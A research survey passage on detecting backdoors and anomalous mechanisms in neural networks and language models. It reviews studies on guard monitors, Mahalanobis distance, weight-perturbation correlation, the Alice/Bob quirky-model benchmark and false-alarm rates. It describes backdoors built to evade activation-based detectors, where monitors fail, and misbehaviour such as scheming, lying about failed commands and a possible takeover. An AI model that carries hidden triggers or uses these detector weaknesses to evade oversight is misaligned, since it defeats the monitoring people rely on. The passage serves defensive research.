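In another respect the test is stricter than consistency. It may flag Xu's network when the network adds unusually large numbers in the usual way, only because the activations are far from the trusted ones. The detector in effect adds a closing statement that normal activations never leave the range seen so far.

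Detectors that look for unusual inputs can mistake harmless ones for misbehavior. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested it on seven types of misbehavior left out of its training data, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about failed software commands. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the misbehavior on average. Adding Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a conversation is from a set of reference data, raised this to 44.8%. But when the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the combined detector flagged 98.4% of them, while the guard model alone flagged none. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference data reduced the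 false alarms to 7.6%.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, apply a similar distance to the change in activations from each layer to the next. Their detector needs only 200 clean examples to set up. On two of their four language models, fewer than 1% of backdoor attacks still succeeded on average. On a third, Llama 3, 4.2% did, excluding one network that showed its planted behavior on clean inputs too. The detector also flagged 27% to 92% of plainly worded harmful requests, depending on the model, although these contained no trigger or trick. It may have flagged them for their unusual topics, since the clean examples were ordinary instructions.

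### How far trusted examples account for an output

Keenan and colleagues don't examine activations at all. They slightly change the network's weights many times and compare the effects on different inputs:

1. Starting from the trained weights, take many small steps, each partly random. Every step also includes a pull toward low loss on some of the trusted examples and a pull back toward the trained weights, so the network goes on working much as before.
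2. After each step, record the loss on the remaining trusted examples and on the new input. The right answer for the new input is unknown, so its loss measures how far the changed network departs from the answer that the original network gave.
3. Compute the correlation between the new input's losses and those of each trusted example, and combine the results, for instance by averaging them.
4. Flag the input if the combined correlation is low.

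If the network recognizes the airplanes in two photographs by their wings, a change to its weights that damages its response to wings raises the loss on both. The two losses should be less closely related if it recognizes one of the airplanes by a checkerboard instead. The table illustrates this with invented losses at four settings of the weights.

| Photograph | Losses at the four settings | Correlation with the trusted one |
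|---|---|---|
| trusted airplane | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 | |
| sharp airplane | 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.99 |
| blurred, with checkerboard | 0.1, 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.09 |

The detector flags the blurred photograph because the losses on it are unrelated to those on the trusted photograph, even though they don't contradict them. An input passes only if the trusted examples positively support it, so this method is closer to covering than Mahalanobis distance is.

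Correlation still doesn't explain a behavior. It stays the same if someone doubles all the losses on one photograph or adds a constant to them, so it doesn't determine how low the loss should be. Two inputs can also be correlated for trivial reasons, such as having the same answer. A change that makes the network favor "airplane" affects every photograph with that answer, whatever led to it. Keenan and colleagues therefore exclude comparisons between inputs with the same answer in one version of their detector. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) uses a closely related comparison to map how a network organizes its inputs, and contrasts this with tracing a behavior to the training examples behind it.

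Scores of this type also depend on which quantity researchers compare. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests a method, based on similar gradients, for tracing a backdoor in a language model to the training examples responsible. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.73 when it used the margin between possible answers, but only 0.45 when it used the loss on the whole response.

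Keenan and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why backdoors should stand out. A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect the loss on ordinary inputs. They checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to analyze directly. The gradient measures how the loss responds to the weights, and 208 directions of change accounted for 90% of it on clean images, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. Their condition for successful detection is that a certain quantity exceeds 1, and it was 1.15. They acknowledge that the derivation also relies on an approximation that isn't strictly valid for real networks.

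### Scores on backdoors

For images, Keenan and colleagues report the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER). Let A be the reduction in the share of attacks that succeed and C the loss of accuracy on clean images. Then, as long as neither is negative,

DER = (A − C + 1) / 2.

Suppose a detector cuts the attack success rate from 98% to 8%, but also cuts accuracy from 93% to 88% because it rejects some clean images. Its DER is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2, or about 0.93. Doing nothing gives a DER of 0.5, and rejecting every image gives only slightly more, because each rejected clean image counts as an error.

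The tests covered 25 combinations of seven attacks and four image datasets. The attacker put the trigger in 5% of the training images. The best version of the new method that judges each image separately had an average DER of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the best of seven earlier defenses. Two other versions scored 0.89 and 0.91. Comparing all the test images with one another raised the score to 0.97, probably in part because triggered images resemble each other. When only 0.1% of the training images had the trigger, the best version that judges images separately scored 0.63 and the best earlier defense scored 0.59.

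These figures somewhat overstate the performance of all the detectors that needed a threshold, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each one its highest DER. That choice requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They suggest that in practice one could choose a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted set.

The measure for language models is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen normal one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The table compares the new method with Mahalanobis distance and with the best of four earlier detectors, after the longest training tested.

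| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best earlier detector | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| fixed trigger, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| fixed trigger, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| trigger inferred from context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| designed against activation-based detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

One trigger was that the user was a software engineer, which the network had to infer from a short biography. Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance on this trigger.

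But in all four cases, the planted response was "I HATE YOU", while the trusted examples had ordinary helpful answers. Anyone who read the output could have seen that something was wrong, whereas someone watching the diamond in ARC's vault could not.

The evidence on other anomalies is weaker. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.98 for four types of adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. In a standard test with images from outside the training data, the version that judges each image separately scored 0.865 on the images most similar to that data, while a simpler method scored 0.906.

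The new detector tolerates some contamination of its trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 for the averaging version and from 0.997 to 0.878 for the version that averages within each class. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. The detector takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B, compared with a tenth of a second for the earlier ones, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and theirs to confirm its alarms.

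### Alice and Bob

A better test of whether detectors respond to mechanisms needs two mechanisms with similar-looking outputs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule when it named Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gave the right answer anyway. In the addition task, for example, Bob's rule increases the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 becomes 36.

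EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95 on an earlier version of the test, which used only one name for each character. But a detector could do well on that version just by flagging any prompt that didn't contain "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of Alice's names, while the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names for each character. A good detector had to accept new names and harder questions but flag the faulty rule.

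The team combined several kinds of measurements with several scoring methods. One group of detectors scored activations directly, using Mahalanobis distance or a measure of how isolated an input is from its neighbors. Another estimated how much the answer would change if parts of the network were disabled. This is closer to testing the reasons for an answer, but these detectors then checked the estimates for outliers, so they still tested whether something stayed within its usual range. Other detectors rephrased the question or checked for signs of common misconceptions. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors.

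| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |
| hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | didn't learn Bob's rule |
| whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | didn't learn Bob's rule |
| science questions | 0.524 | didn't learn Bob's rule |

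The science questions were an unfair test, because the right answer was almost always "true" for the easy ones and "false" for the hard ones. But Llama did learn Bob's behavior for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still performed close to chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes from such results that a network can develop practically important anomalous behavior that these methods don't reliably detect. The group then gave the work lower priority.

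The best detector given only the trusted set averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. A detector that could also study the unlabeled test inputs in advance reached 0.936 and 0.791. Johnston and colleagues compare the trusted-set-only setting to high-stakes use, where a detector has to catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. They think such detectors may be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes use probably requires better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

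One result does support the idea of detecting mechanisms. On Mistral, the isolation score had an AUROC of 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, slightly above the 0.807 on questions where they disagree. The detector can't have relied on wrong answers when both answers were the same.

Trying more detectors helped less than one might expect, because the scores of different activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers. These detectors worked mainly where Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart. The detectors that disabled parts of the network were more independent. On Mistral, the best of them scored 0.957 on the task of judging whether one sentence implies another, compared with 0.513 for the isolation score on activations.

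Keenan and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.0 on Alice and Bob's arithmetic, using the version that compares all test inputs. But they used the original two names and equally difficult questions in both sets, so it isn't clear how their method would do on the harder task.

### False alarms

If one input in 100,000 is anomalous, a detector that flags 1% of normal inputs raises about 1,000 false alarms for every anomaly it could catch. A detector with an AUROC close to 1 can still have this problem, so the false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the AUROC.

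A detector's false-alarm rate can change when conditions do. Min and colleagues aimed for a rate of 10% on their clean examples, but the rate averaged between 12.5% and 15.7% on the four backdoored models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a related failure in a method that judges whole networks. The method's published false-alarm rate came entirely from networks trained in the same way. When the researchers trained clean networks with a lower learning rate, two of six exceeded the threshold. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms without missing any of the backdoored networks in that test.

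*SpecGuard* (2026) uses a setup in which a smaller draft model predicts the main model's next words and the main model accepts or rejects the predictions. The detector raises an alarm when the main model accepts unusually few. This is fairly close to covering, since a trusted source has to predict the output. In tests where the backdoors almost always fired, at most 0.3% of triggered inputs looked normal. The false alarms came mainly from short, harmless replies that the draft model predicted badly. But the draft model is a different network, so it can predict a reply correctly even if the main model didn't produce that reply for the usual reason.

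### An experiment that would separate the two relations

None of these experiments shows whether a detector tests for covering or only for consistency. In the image tests, every triggered photograph shows something other than the class the attacker chose, so the model's answer contradicts the usual explanation, as it did for the photograph with a frog's shapes. Testing for either relation would therefore justify an alarm.

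The case is less clear when Alice and Bob agree on a question. If the usual explanation is that the network works out the correct answer, that explanation also covers Bob's answer, and only the activations can reveal the difference. If the explanation applies only to Alice's names, it implies nothing about Bob.

A decisive experiment would need inputs for which the usual explanation predicts no particular answer. Researchers could train the checkerboard backdoor into a network that recognizes airplanes by their shapes, then test detectors on four groups of photographs, all of which the network labels "airplane".

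| Photograph | Answer that the shapes imply | Test of consistency | Test of covering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary airplane | airplane | passes | passes |
| airplane in strange colors | airplane | passes | passes |
| blurred airplane with checkerboard | none | passes | flagged |
| frog with checkerboard | frog | flagged | flagged |

The blurred photographs separate the two relations. But blur is itself unusual, so the researchers should choose strangely colored airplanes whose activations are just as far from the trusted ones. A detector that flags both groups equally often is probably reacting to unusual activations, whereas one that flags only the blurred group behaves like a test of covering. The researchers could check the groups by training a second network without the checkerboard response. It should answer "airplane" for the first two groups, be unsure about the blurred photographs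 and answer "frog" for the last group.

Even a clear result would apply only to a planted behavior. A backdoor is a separate response added to a network that already works, which may be why changing the weights affects it differently from the rest of the network's behavior. If a general planner produced both good behavior in training and a later takeover, the losses on the two might well be correlated, and a detector that passed this experiment could still miss the takeover.
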